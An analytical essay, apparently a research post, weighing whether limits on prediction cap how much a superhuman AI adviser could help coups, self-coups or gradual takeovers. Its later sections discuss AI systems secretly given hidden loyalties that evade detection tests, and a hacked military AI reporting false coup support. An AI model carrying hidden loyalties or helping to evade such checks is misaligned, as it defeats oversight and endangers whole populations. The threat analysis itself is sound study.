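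Kosoy also objected that the argument would deny differences in planning ability that we already observe. Barak and Edelman could dispute some of those differences. They say there is little evidence that leadership talent can be measured or transfers from one job to another, and mention that Steve Jobs did much better at Apple than at his other computer company, NeXT. But a ten-year-old would have run either company worse than Jobs did. Planning ability therefore matters up to the level of a competent adult, and whether it stops mattering not far above that level depends on the second premise.

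An AI would need an elaborate strategy that works, and it would also have to know beforehand which one that is. A commenter on their blog therefore asked too much of them in arguing that they would have to rule out every such strategy because the AI needs only one.

### Ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts

A planner who wants to steer events has to know what each action would change, and most forecasting contests don't test this. An ordinary forecast gives the chance of a coup attempt this year. A conditional forecast gives the chance of an attempt in a year when the president arrests a general. A causal forecast estimates how arresting a general would change the chance of an attempt.

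The last two are easy to confuse. Suppose 200 out of a thousand presidents face a plot in the army. Those 200 are more likely than the others to arrest someone.

| Situation | Presidents | Coup attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Plot, general arrested | 100 | 20 |
| Plot, nobody arrested | 100 | 40 |
| No plot, general arrested | 50 | 2 |
| No plot, nobody arrested | 750 | 15 |

The 1,000 presidents faced 77 attempts, so the ordinary forecast is 7.7%. Of the 150 who arrested a general, 22 (about 15%) faced an attempt. Of the 850 who didn't, 55 (about 6%) faced one. Both conditional forecasts are correct, and together they seem to show that arrests are dangerous.

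But arrests halve the risk when there is a plot, from 40% to 20%, and double it when there isn't, from 2% to 4%. If presidents in each group were otherwise alike, there would be 72 coup attempts if all thousand made arrests and 96 if none did, so arrests reduce the risk on average. The conditional forecasts wrongly suggest that arrests raise the risk, because plots cause both arrests and coup attempts.

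Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that one can build a causal forecast by combining conditional ones, as the table does with plots. Ten such yes-or-no facts would require 2^10, or 1,024, branches. It would be absurd to ask people to forecast that many, but an AI system would need only some extra computing. At least one company already tries something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method fails if the forecaster leaves out a fact that matters, and a president's records are likely to miss a secret plot.

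### How well AI makes each kind of forecast

In late 2026, the best AI systems are about as good as the best people at ordinary forecasts, but apparently still worse at conditional ones. The institute's researchers wouldn't guess whether AI was better or worse at conditional forecasts than an average intelligent person. They expected it to improve gradually, and planned an experiment that should measure its ability better within a few months.

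Causal forecasts are hard to score because history happens only once. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, avoided this problem by using Freeciv, a computer game modelled on Civilization, in which rival nations found cities, develop technologies and fight wars. The forecaster reads a report on a game after 60 turns and predicts what will be true at later points, up to turn 270. The researchers then continue the game and score the forecasts. To ask a causal question, they copy the saved game, change one thing and continue from the copy. The two changes they tried were making a nation a republic and giving it 500 gold.

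All nine AI models in the main comparison made more accurate forecasts on average when they were told about the change. The improvements were small, and these were only pilot tests. In a separate check on Claude Opus 4.5, adding a meaningless condition to the questions hardly affected its Brier score, which went from 0.169 to 0.165. Adding the real change of government raised the score to 0.360, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always saying 50%. Lee and colleagues infer that the model was responding to the change itself and not just to the word "if", though it seems to have responded badly.

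The models also struggled with ordinary questions about the game. The nine models' average Brier score was 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead and 0.264 for events 210 turns ahead. All nine date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. Freeciv is much simpler than politics, and its computer players follow fixed rules, so they don't adapt to an opponent as people do.

Lee and colleagues suggest replaying the game many times from the same position with different random numbers. This would show how often an event happens from that position, and so how much of a forecaster's error was irreducible. Nobody can replay a country's history this way, but in the game researchers could directly measure how much forecasts could still improve.

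A companion paper, *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026), found that more capable models made worse forecasts of quantities that grow faster and faster but may suddenly collapse or change course. Lee and colleagues give an example from Freeciv, where nations' treasuries late in the game fell below the models' pessimistic estimates about half the time, when this should have happened only 10% of the time. An adviser with the same weakness might tell a president with fast-growing support that it would keep growing, and miss the risk of a revolt.

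AI does better at predicting the results of experiments, which measure causal effects because researchers assign the treatment at random. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave AI models the published plans of economic studies, nearly all of them randomised, whose results came out after the models' training data ended. GPT-6 Astra forecast 862 effects from 21 papers. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. Five of the six models also estimated their own uncertainty roughly correctly, as their 80% prediction ranges contained the result between 75% and 83% of the time.

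Vivalt compared the models with simple rules, not with people. But *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* reports that a much older model, GPT-4, matched the pooled forecasts of people on 70 American survey experiments, although it overestimated the size of the effects. Vivalt's studies had unusually detailed plans, which may have made their results easier to forecast. The models may also have seen some results despite the precautions.

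These experiments cover interventions that researchers can try on thousands of people, such as a message or a payment. They include some of what a would-be autocrat does, but not his most dangerous decisions. AI may also be least reliable when a policy has a surprising effect. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested models on 40 cases from published policy research and found that the models could use causal knowledge but failed when the right answer was counterintuitive. The table's example of arrests provoking a coup when there was no plot could be such a case.

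A government can run its own experiments. It might send different messages to randomly chosen districts and see which messages raise its support. An AI adviser could design these trials and learn from the results. But a ruler deciding whether to arrest the head of the army can't run such a trial, because there is only one head of the army, and would have to rely on the adviser's forecast of what the arrest would cause.

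## Whether small advantages add up to decisive ones

A ruler who corrects his course after every step makes many small decisions, and an adviser might improve each only slightly. Scott Alexander roughly estimates that when a good market gives events a 50% chance, even the best possible forecaster would give the ones that happen an average chance of only 54% to 62%. The fourth premise of the ceiling argument, that advantages of this size don't add up to a decisive one, holds in some contests but is badly wrong in others.

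An actor's edge is the amount by which his chance of a good decision exceeds a rival's. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, argues that small edges matter. It answers critics who point out that for many problems, the computing needed rises steeply with the problem's size. The critics infer that a much more powerful machine could solve only slightly larger problems, and would gain little from doing so.

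Gwern replies that small differences can have large effects in a competition. A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second. A shipping company with a 3% profit margin would raise its profit by half if better planning saved it 1.5% of revenue. Small gains can also accumulate. Gwern thinks human intelligence has a small but consistent effect on daily decisions, so its advantage shows over a lifetime as luck starts to cancel out.

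The essay's chess example is less persuasive because it starts with a large advantage. The ratings of Magnus Carlsen at his peak and of Komodo, probably the best program of 2016, imply that Komodo would score about 94% per game against him. Gwern calculates that it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. A player with a 52% chance in each game would win a five-game match only 54% of the time, and would need a match of about 5,000 games to reach 99.8%.

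### Gambler's ruin

Many struggles have no fixed length and end when one side has nothing left. The mathematical model of such a contest is called gambler's ruin. Two players bet one unit at a time, and the winner of each bet takes a unit from the loser. One player starts with n units and has a chance p of winning each bet, and his rival starts with m units. If r = (1 − p)/p, the first player's chance of taking everything is

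(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − rⁿ⁺ᵐ)

or n/(n + m) when the bets are even.

Lehman, Leighton and Meyer, in *Gambler's Ruin*, prove this using an idea of Pascal's. The player stacks his chips and pretends that the bottom one is worth r, the next r², and so on, continuing the series through the rival's chips. Each bet then risks a chip worth rᵏ to win one worth rᵏ⁺¹. The average gain is p × rᵏ⁺¹ − (1 − p) × rᵏ, which is zero because r = (1 − p)/p. Every bet is therefore fair in these pretend values, and so is the whole contest. If both players start with n chips, the rival's are worth rⁿ times as much as the player's. For the contest to be fair, the player's chance w of winning must satisfy w × rⁿ = 1 − w, which gives w = 1/(1 + rⁿ).

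With a 52% chance on each bet, r is about 0.923, and the results are:

| Player's units | Rival's units | Chance of winning everything with even bets | Chance with 52% on each bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 59.9% |
| 50 | 50 | 50% | 98.2% |
| 50 | 5 | 90.9% | 99.4% |
| 5 | 50 | 9.1% | 33.4% |

The edge is the same throughout the last column, but its effect depends on the length of the contest. Between players with equal resources, it raises the chance of winning by 10 percentage points in a short contest, which lasts about 25 bets on average, and by 48 points in a long one, which lasts about 1,200. A player who already has ten times his rival's resources gains much less, because he would probably have won anyway.

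The worse player should therefore try to shorten the contest. With 50 units each, he has less than a 2% chance of winning if they bet one unit at a time, but a 48% chance if they bet everything at once. A weak faction facing a better-advised government has a similar reason to gamble on a single night instead of competing for years.

### Grinold's rule

Investors have a formula for the value of repeating a small edge. In 1989 Richard Grinold proposed what he called the fundamental law of active management, which Michaud, Esch and Michaud (2019), in *Estimation Error and the "Fundamental Law of Active Management"*, state as

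performance ≈ skill × √(number of independent bets)

Skill is the correlation between an investor's forecasts and what happens. Performance is the average gain over a benchmark, divided by how much that gain varies. For simple bets at even odds, a skill of 0.02 means being right 51% of the time. Performance is then 0.02 × √10,000, or 2.0, over 10,000 such bets, but only 0.06 over 10 bets.

The expected lead from a small advantage grows in proportion to the number of bets, while the typical effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number. Someone who is right 51% of the time gains 0.02 units per one-unit bet on average, so after 10,000 bets his expected lead is 200 units. Luck typically moves the total by about 100 units either way, so he will finish ahead about 98% of the time. After 10 bets his expected lead is 0.2 units, while luck typically moves the total by about 3. He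 will finish ahead 40% of the time, behind 35% of the time and level otherwise.

Grinold and his co-author Ronald Kahn compared a successful investor to a casino, which has a small advantage on each spin of the roulette wheel and relies on many spins. Michaud and colleagues, who run an investment firm, think the comparison is misleading. A casino knows that its advantage is positive and constant, while an investor's skill may vary or even turn negative. Investors also use their best information first. If an analyst suddenly has to cover twice as many companies, he will probably know less about each. Grinold and Kahn allowed for this by saying that more bets help "provided the skill can be maintained".

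A ruler can run a copy of an AI adviser for each province, which may avoid the analyst's problem, but the copies would tend to make the same mistakes at the same time. *Active Risk and Information Ratio* (Qian and Hua, 2004) shows that when an investor's skill rises and falls across all his bets together, his performance equals his average skill divided by how much his measured skill varies from one period to the next. Suppose a planner's underlying skill averages 0.02 and typically varies by 0.02 from year to year. His performance over a year of 10,000 bets is about 0.9, compared with 2.0 if his skill were constant, and making more bets that year could not raise it above 1.

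Qian and Hua tested 60 ways of choosing American stocks on data from 1987 to 2003. They set each one to have a risk of 5% a year according to a standard model, but the actual risk averaged 7.7%. In politics, an adviser that misunderstood rural voters could send a million of them carefully tailored messages that were all wrong for the same reason.

### Plans whose steps must all succeed

A small edge is much less useful in a plan with ten steps that must all succeed. If each step independently has an 80% chance of success, the whole plan has a chance of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Raising each step's chance to 85% raises the plan's to about 20%. *Complexity no Bar to AI* calls this kind of sequence a "leaky pipeline" and stresses that a small improvement at every stage can greatly increase the final output.

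That is correct, since the plan's chance of success nearly doubles. But it still fails four times in five, and every step would need a 93% chance for the whole plan to have an even chance. AI forecasters use the same arithmetic. FutureSearch gave only a 7% chance of halving the rate of colds. According to the explanation reprinted by Astral Codex Ten, the forecast was low because several things had to go right together. Scientists had to overcome more than 200 viruses, regulators had to approve the results in time, and people had to bother using them.

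A good adviser would probably restructure such a plan before trying to improve each step. If the planner can retry each failed step once, the 80% steps become 96% steps and the plan's chance of success rises from 11% to 66%. Cutting the plan from ten steps to five raises it to 33%. Both changes help more than five extra points of skill at each step, and neither requires better forecasting. Barak and Edelman were therefore right to distrust "three-dimensional chess".

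Multiplying the probabilities can also understate a plan's chance of success. If all ten steps depend on whether the army is fed up with the president, they will tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, the whole plan would have the same 80% chance as any single step. Dependence between outcomes therefore helps someone who needs every step to work, although it hurts someone who relies on many separate bets.

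### Conditions for compounding

A small edge can become decisive only if the contest includes many decisions whose outcomes are largely independent. The winner of one round must also be able to reinvest his gains in the next and survive his losses, and his rivals must not catch up.

Bets are easily correlated, and even a slight correlation can greatly reduce the advantage of making many of them. If every pair of 10,000 bets has a correlation of 0.01, they are equivalent to about 99 independent bets. By Grinold's rule, a skill of 0.02 then gives a performance of 0.2, instead of the 2.0 it would give if all 10,000 were independent.

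Reinvestment makes gains grow faster, but it magnifies luck as well as skill. In the contest with 5 units each, suppose every unit the better player wins raises his chance of winning later bets by 2 percentage points, and every unit he loses lowers it by 2. His chance of winning everything falls slightly, from 59.9% to 58.5%, because whoever is lucky early tends to stay ahead. A dominant position is therefore weaker evidence of its holder's greater skill when gains can be reinvested.

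A player's ability to survive losses depends largely on how much he risks. Someone with a 52% chance of winning each even bet who always stakes 4% of his money will typically have about 2.2 times his starting money after 1,000 bets. If he stakes 10% each time, he will typically lose almost two-thirds of it, even though every bet favours him. A clever adviser therefore can't protect a ruler who gets overconfident and risks too much on each decision.

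If rivals catch up, an early edge soon becomes too small to distinguish from luck. Someone with a 52% chance of winning each of 10,000 one-unit, even-money bets can expect to finish 400 units ahead, give or take about 100 from luck. If his rivals match him after the first 100 bets, his expected lead stays at 4 units, too small to notice against that variation.

### What AI traders have earned

Prediction markets, where people buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, come close to meeting these conditions. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, in The Straits Times, reports that Theo Summer, a co-founder of Preseen, used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million in seven months on the American market Kalshi. That amounts to doubling the money nearly sixteen times, or about once every two weeks. The Hindustan Times ranks it as the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. It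 also reports a more ordinary gain by FutureSearch, whose $100,000 Kalshi portfolio had grown by 6% since June.

An AI system can bet on hundreds of markets a week, many of them largely unrelated, such as the price of oil and the success of a pop song. A trader can reinvest his winnings and can lose only what he stakes. Human rivals were slow at first. According to Astral Codex Ten, a person might need several hours to find a mispriced contract and several more to work out what to bet. Preseen missed the top five in the September Metaculus Cup, so its founder may owe his profits more to finding and making many bets quickly than to having the most accurate forecasts.

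The compounding soon ran into limits. A trader can put only a few thousand dollars into a typical mispriced contract before the price corrects. Summer told Astral Codex Ten that he could not multiply his money by as much again in another seven months, because his system had already taken the easy money and people with similar systems were arriving. His co-founder, Veniamin Veselovsky, told The Straits Times that AI forecasting systems would soon dominate these markets.

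*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) tested election forecasts by asking whether a trader who believed them would have made money. Forecasting models had no advantage over the market on American Senate races. They may have had one on House races, which attracted about a fortieth as much money, but there were too few House races to be sure. If advantages last mainly where few people are competing, a would-be autocrat should find them easier to keep in obscure appointments than in a presidential race.

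AI traders have also lost money. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six leading AI models $10,000 each to trade with between January and March 2026. The models could search the web and keep notes, and they made new decisions every 15 to 45 minutes. On Kalshi, each model lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of its money. On another market, Polymarket, where they started a month later, they lost 1.1% on average. Models that did more research did no better. These were general-purpose models without the additions that forecasting companies build, and newer ones may do better. Frequent decisions magnify a disadvantage as well as an edge. Lehman and colleagues calculate that a roulette player who bets a dollar at a time on red, with a 47% chance of winning each bet, has less than one chance in 37,000 of getting $100 ahead before he goes broke, even if he starts with billions.

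The successes are also a selected sample, because newspapers rarely report on people who lose money with an AI system. In *Beyond Profit Rankings*, Jia and Sun (2026) examined 1,541,104 Polymarket accounts and found that 69% had lost money, while the top 1% had made 89% of all profits. Some of those winners must simply have been lucky. If that many people each started with $35 and bet everything on sixteen fair coin flips in a row, about 24 would finish with $2.3 million.

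This doesn't mean Summer was lucky. Thousands of small winning bets would be very hard to explain by chance, but sixteen large ones would not be, given how many people were trying. The bets also have to be reasonably independent to be strong evidence of skill. In simulations, Jia and Sun found that when a statistical test ignored the connections between events, 12.5% to 39.4% of the traders it identified as skilful were not. When the test correctly allowed for those connections, the figure was under 1%.

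Biographers of successful autocrats can easily mistake luck for strategic genius. If a thousand ambitious officers and politicians each took ten gambles with even odds, about one of them would win all ten by chance.

### How the conditions apply to politics

Bids for power differ a great deal in how well they meet the conditions. These are rough judgements:

| Condition | Political career | Election campaign | Coup | Takeover from within office |
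|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many decisions | Yes, over decades | Yes, over months | Few that count | Yes, over years |
| Independent outcomes | Partly | Weakly | Weakly | Partly |
| Gains can be reinvested | Yes | Somewhat | Mostly after it succeeds | Yes |
| Survivable losses | Usually | Usually | Rarely | Usually, until he loses office |
| Rivals do not catch up | Doubtful | Doubtful | Possible for a night | Likely if he can hold them back |

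Small advantages compound fairly well in a political career. A politician makes thousands of choices about whom to help and which quarrels to avoid, and each office brings contacts, money and publicity that help him win the next. He can often recover from a defeat. Richard Nixon lost the presidential election of 1960 and the race for governor of California in 1962, then won the presidency in 1968. But a career also has steps that must all succeed, because a party has only one leader at a time, and a politician's fortunes depend on his party's. Rivals can also buy similar advice, unless somebody stops them.

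Election campaigns make even more decisions, such as which voters to visit and which message to send them. But most of these affect a single result, and a recession or a scandal can move every district in the same direction. Suppose two parties are level in the polls and the final margin typically differs from the polls by 3 points. An adviser who adds half a point to one party's margin raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. That is well worth paying for but far from decisive, and by the next election the other party can copy whatever worked.

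Coups meet the fewest conditions for small advantages to add up. Roughly half of all attempts succeed, and an adviser who raised a plotter's chance to 60% would still leave him a 40% chance of prison or death. Most plotters don't get a second attempt at power, so they can't rely on the average of many tries. There are exceptions, such as Hugo Chávez, who led a failed coup in Venezuela in 1992, spent two years in prison and won the presidency in 1998.

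A small edge can still help a plotter during the preparations. Suppose he has to approach twenty officers, and each has a 2% chance of reporting him. He has a 67% chance of getting through all twenty without betrayal. If an adviser who is slightly better at judging loyalty cuts the risk to 1% per officer, that chance rises to 82%. The fourth premise therefore doesn't hold completely, even for coups.

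The premise is weakest for a takeover from within office. A president makes appointments, drafts laws and sets budgets for years, and can use each gain to get the next. A friendly court may approve an election law that wins him more seats, and the new legislators may confirm more friendly judges. If he loses a vote, he can usually try again with a different bill. He may also be able to keep rivals from catching up by cutting off their money or their access to the best AI systems. But he starts with far more resources than the opposition, so he might well succeed without an adviser, as the player with 50 units against 5 usually does.

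Elections remain the main danger to a would-be autocrat, because he can lose everything in one day. If he needs to win three and has a 60% chance in each, his chance of winning all three is about 22%. If he uses each term to tilt the next election, so that his chances are 60%, 75% and 90%, his chance of winning all three rises to about 41%. An adviser who added ten percentage points to his chance in the first election would raise that to about 47%.

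## Where prediction matters in a seizure of power

Small advantages add up best for a leader who already governs, but AI could also help him in ways that have little to do with prediction. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) lists strategic planning, weapons development, persuasion and cyber offence among the AI capabilities that could help a small group seize a country. If the ceiling argument is right, strategic planning should be among the least useful of these.

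Davidson and his co-authors use "coup" broadly, to include takeovers by people already in office. They describe three dangers. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, someone could build AI systems with hidden loyalties, and a few people could have capabilities that everyone else lacks.

### What the AI scenarios owe to foresight

Most of the military AI scenarios in Forethought's report require little foresight. For example, an army might buy robots that obey the head of state even when his orders are illegal. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says that a president with such an army would need no "super genius strategy AI", because the strategy is obvious. He finds it "a lot less clear" that a president could seize power with a superhuman adviser alone. He thinks the adviser's most obvious use would be to work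 out how to get loyal AI into the army and the government.

Prediction matters to a ruler who relies on human soldiers because they may refuse an order. If his soldiers were machines built to obey him, he would not need to predict whether they would comply. The argument that unpredictability puts a ceiling on what a strategist can do therefore barely applies to this route, which depends on whether armies come to rely on fully autonomous weapons and who controls them.

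Prediction matters more in the scenarios without military AI. In one, a head of state with exclusive access to superhuman AI wins landslides with perfectly targeted messages. He prosecutes opponents selectively, stages a cyber attack that he blames on a foreign power, claims emergency powers and finally dissolves the legislature. The prosecutions require a lot of cheap legal labour, and the cyber attack requires hacking skill. Only the messages depend much on predicting people, and a government can test those before sending them widely. Nothing in the scenario requires an accurate forecast of events years away.

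The landslides are the least convincing part, because an adviser who adds half a point to a party's margin can decide only a close election. The report simply assumes that superhuman persuasion would add much more.

Forethought also expects that AI could put orders of magnitude more labour into strategic planning than the whole world does today. The ceiling argument applies directly to this claim, since even vastly better information may extend a forecast only a little. But the extra labour can also go into reading every law in force or preparing for many different outcomes, neither of which requires predicting further ahead.

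Davidson expects AI to become skilled at strategic planning later than at coding or mathematics, where it gets quick automatic feedback. To learn political strategy, it would need information about the results of many different actions in a complicated society. History books contain some of that information, but they rarely show what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

### Military coups as contests over expectations

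Singh's *Seizing Power* draws on 471 coup attempts and 300 hours of interviews with participants to explain why some coups succeed. According to *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, Good Authority's review of the book, Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others do, and rejects the idea that the stronger or more popular side wins. Most officers want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side, so each tries to guess whom the rest will support.

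Suppose an army has a hundred units. Ten will fight for the president whatever happens, and ten will fight for the plotters. The other eighty will join whichever side they expect to win, giving that side ninety units. An adviser who could read every officer's mind would learn only that most of them were waiting to see what the others did. The adviser could not reduce the uncertainty until the officers' expectations began to shift, which might not happen until the coup was under way.

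Now suppose that sixty units would fight for the president whatever happened. The plotters can't win, and an adviser who knew the officers well could tell them so. With better information, an adviser can therefore identify a hopeless coup more easily than one that will succeed.

Real armies probably fall between these examples, since officers differ in how much support they need to see before they join. Public facts can also reduce some of the uncertainty. Another review, in Australian Outlook, notes that Singh found a high correlation between the rank of a coup's leaders and the coup's success. Public opinion seems less useful. The reviewer in Good Authority once argued that another coup in Lesotho was unlikely because most citizens rejected military rule, and she admits she was wrong to rely on polls in this way.

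If expectations decide the outcome, influencing them is more useful than forecasting them. In one of Forethought's scenarios, senior officers hack an AI system that the whole military consults and make it report that their coup already has broad support, which would need no superhuman foresight. Nobody can foresee what the undecided officers will do, but a side that can change their beliefs doesn't have to, so the third premise of the ceiling argument is only partly right about coups.

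### Why half of coups succeed

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, counted 457 attempts by soldiers or other members of the state to overthrow a country's leader. The plotters succeeded in 227 of these (49.7%), meaning that they held power for at least seven days. The success rate was between 46% and 56% in Africa, the Americas, Asia and the Middle East. It was lower in Europe, but Europe had only 12 attempts.

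These figures make a coup look like the toss of a coin, which no adviser could predict. Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, offers a different explanation, which is that the rate reflects when plotters choose to act. Suppose success is worth G to a plotter, failure costs him L, and his chance of success is p. An attempt is worthwhile if pG is greater than (1 − p)L, or

p > L/(G + L)

If plotters act as soon as their chance of success is high enough to justify the risk, and failure would hurt them as much as success would benefit them, half of all attempts will succeed in any country. Capozza's account is a theoretical model, but it would explain why the success rate varies so little between regions. It would also mean that the success rate is very weak evidence of how predictable coups are.

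The data leave out plots that never became attempts. Powell and Thyne excluded plots and rumours because governments often invent them to justify repression. So nobody knows how many plotters gave up, or how many the police caught first. *Coups and regimes*, a chapter on how regime type affects coups, uses a later version of the same data and counts 491 attempts since 1950, or about 4% of country-years. It assumes that no plotter would act without some assurance of success.

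### Openings and doomed attempts

An adviser might help a plotter most by telling him whether to act at all. Suppose that half of the plots that look like even bets have an 80% chance of success and the other half have a 20% chance. A plotter gains one unit if he succeeds and loses one if he fails. If he can't tell the two kinds of plot apart, he gains nothing on average. With an adviser who can, he acts only on the better plots and gains an average of 0.6 units from each, or 0.3 for every plot he considers, even though the adviser hasn't improved any plot's chances.

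This is a serious objection to the ceiling argument because it requires only short-range foresight and one good decision. But it assumes that someone can tell good plots from bad ones, which no one could do in the army with eighty undecided units.

Spotting a rare opening for a coup is harder than ruling out a bad attempt, because most predictions of rare events, such as civil wars, are false alarms. Suppose a coup would probably succeed on only one day in a thousand. If an adviser correctly flagged 90% of those days and mistakenly flagged 1% of the others, about ten of every eleven days it flagged would be wrong.

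The same adviser would almost always be right when it advised against acting, but so would a machine that gave that advice every day, like the blue parrot in Zeira's story that always predicted peace. Advice against acting is useful only to a plotter who would otherwise have acted, and it helps him avoid prison rather than gain power.

An adviser that constantly watched for opportunities could still make attempts more common. Forethought suspects that many people would seize power only if they happened to be in a position to, which is one reason it thinks safeguards could prevent most attempts. The adviser might notice opportunities that these people would have missed.

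### South Korea's failed martial law

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024. Lawmakers broke through a blockade of soldiers and police at the National Assembly and voted within hours to repeal martial law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April. In February 2026 another court sentenced him to life in prison for insurrection, and he appealed.

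Writing in Asia Times, the political scientists John Chin and Joseph Wright describe a self-coup as a leader already in office seizing more power illegally. Powell and Thyne leave such cases out of their data. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, found 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022.

The declaration stunned most South Koreans, although some opposition politicians had been warning of martial law for months. Ro, Croissant and Kuehn (2025) trace the crisis to years of polarisation and Yoon's politicisation of the security services. They also name more immediate causes, including investigations of his wife and the opposition's landslide in the 2024 parliamentary election. Someone who knew all this could have judged the risk unusually high, but could not have known the date unless Yoon or one of his few confidants revealed it.

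Yoon needed to predict, among other things, how North Korea would react to provocation. Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) describes his conviction for ordering drone flights over Pyongyang around October 2024 to create a pretext for martial law. His lawyers said the flights were a response to balloons carrying rubbish from the North. If the court is right, Yoon misjudged how one opponent would react, since North Korea made threats but didn't attack.

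It was much easier to predict what the Assembly would do. The constitution allowed a majority of its 300 members to end martial law, and opposition parties held well over half the seats. Those two facts were enough to predict how a vote would go. The 190 members who reached the chamber all voted to end martial law.

Whether soldiers would use force to stop elected politicians from voting was harder to judge, and the soldiers themselves may not have known beforehand. An adviser couldn't have been certain what they would do. But it could have told Yoon that he was relying on them to attack a parliament on live television, in a country that had been a democracy since the late 1980s. It would probably have advised him not to try. (The attempt may look more hopeless in hindsight than it did that evening.)

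Yoon did not want much advice. According to the Korea Herald's *Yoon Suk Yeol's sentence rises to 7 years in prison on appeal*, he told six ministers of his plan that night, then summoned six more to reach the quorum for a cabinet meeting. He began the meeting when four of the second six had arrived, and never notified the other seven ministers. Several of those present later testified that he told them of a decision he had already made. If he was keeping the plan secret, he might have been more willing to consult a private machine than a minister who could leak it, but he might equally have ignored its advice.

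The third premise fits Yoon's case poorly, because the facts that mattered most were public or would emerge within hours. But nothing in the case suggests that a better forecaster could have made his attempt succeed, and the most accurate forecast may have been that it would fail.

### Takeover from within office

Goldsmith separates rapid self-coups from gradual takeovers, which have no obvious date. Davidson gives the example of Venezuela, which had been a democracy for decades. By 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian, though they might disagree about when it stopped being a democracy. Researchers at the V-Dem Institute in Sweden therefore score countries' institutions every year, and their data include many declines that later stopped or reversed.

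Hugo Chávez's attempt to abolish term limits shows how a leader can proceed without much foresight. In December 2007 Venezuelan voters narrowly rejected constitutional changes that would have let him stand for re-election indefinitely. He remained president and won another referendum in February 2009, so his mistake about the voters delayed him by fourteen months.

A president who works like this mostly needs to judge whether the next step will succeed and whether he could survive if it failed. Nobody could have said in 1999 what Venezuela would look like in 2020, so the first premise may be true of the final outcome, but he doesn't need to predict that outcome. The third premise therefore fails fairly clearly. The fourth is doubtful too, because he can use each gain to obtain the next.

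His opponents can also reverse the steps. Poland's Law and Justice party spent eight years bringing the courts under its influence, then lost its majority in the 2023 election. An adviser that couldn't forecast that election in 2015 might have recommended much the same policy towards the courts and left its employer out of power. The limits on prediction still matter for a leader who has to face voters every few years.

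It is also hard to tell how much a superhuman adviser would add, because several leaders have managed such takeovers with human advisers. Davidson thinks exclusive access to powerful AI could give a president a large advantage in a long struggle with courts and legislators. But some of what AI contributed would again have little to do with strategy. Forethought points out that governments lack the staff to use their legal powers fully, and that officials can refuse or leak an order. Cheap, obedient AI workers would remove both limits even if they predicted politics no better than people do.

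Leaders who extend their power from within office also seem to last longer afterwards. Zhu's *Leadership Transitions and Survival* found that leaders installed by coups had significantly shorter tenures. The difference may partly be because only a leader who is already strong can take over from within.

### A secret plan that lasts for years

A plan that must stay secret for years depends much more on distant events. Forethought describes one in which the head of an AI company gives his systems a hidden loyalty to him. Those systems pass the loyalty on to each new generation, until the army is using AI that will obey him when he chooses.

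The planner would have to predict how people will look for hidden loyalties years later. Davidson imagines a company that trains a system with hidden loyalties and escapes notice until, five years later, someone discovers a new test and applies it to a stored copy. This is much like Popper's example of the wheel, because the planner would have to invent the test to predict it exactly.

He would also get little useful feedback. A president knows the same day if a bill fails, but for the head of the company, silence could mean either that nobody had noticed anything or that investigators were waiting to learn more. And one discovery could end the plan. If the risk of exposure is 10% a year, the secret has a 35% chance of lasting ten years. An adviser who halved the risk would raise that to 60%, but neither the adviser nor the head of the company could check whether the risk had halved.

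Davidson also thinks it may be very hard to predict whether one company's AI systems could end up controlling all the others in the armed forces, because they would use hundreds of different systems in complicated combinations and military contractors would review the designs.

The planner has some ways round these problems. He could wait for a good moment once the systems were in use, and he needs few human accomplices who might betray him. If his AI is far ahead of everyone else's, it might also invent the new tests first and check whether they detect the hidden loyalty. Davidson thinks a superintelligent system could probably devise a workable plan eventually, but that for a long time its honest advice might be that the company would get caught. A president who openly demands loyal AI, on the grounds that he commands the armed forces, avoids this risk.

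### Comparing the routes

The table gives rough judgements of how well each premise holds for each route.

| Route | 1. No forecaster beats base rates beyond a horizon | 2. The best humans are near the limit | 3. Advantage depends on foresight beyond the horizon | 4. Small advantages don't add up | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military coup | Holds, perhaps from a few days ahead | Unknown | Partly holds | Mostly holds | Moderate |
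| Sudden self-coup | Probably holds for the date | Unknown | Mostly fails | Mostly holds | Low |
| Takeover from within office | Probably holds for the final outcome | Unknown | Fails | Mostly fails | Fairly high for the third premise, moderate for the fourth |
| Secret plan over many years | Probably holds | Unknown | Mostly holds | Mostly holds | Low |

Whether the second premise holds is unknown in every row, because nobody has published scores for forecasts that use the private information a government can collect to predict what individual officers or judges will do. Confidence is lowest for the secret plan, which has no historical precedent, and for self-coups, where the judgement relies heavily on South Korea.

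A president can remove checks on power one at a time, and a good adviser would presumably tell him to do that rather than take a route where the premises of the unpredictability argument mostly hold. An ambitious officer can't avoid those routes, because he has no political office from which to remove the checks gradually.
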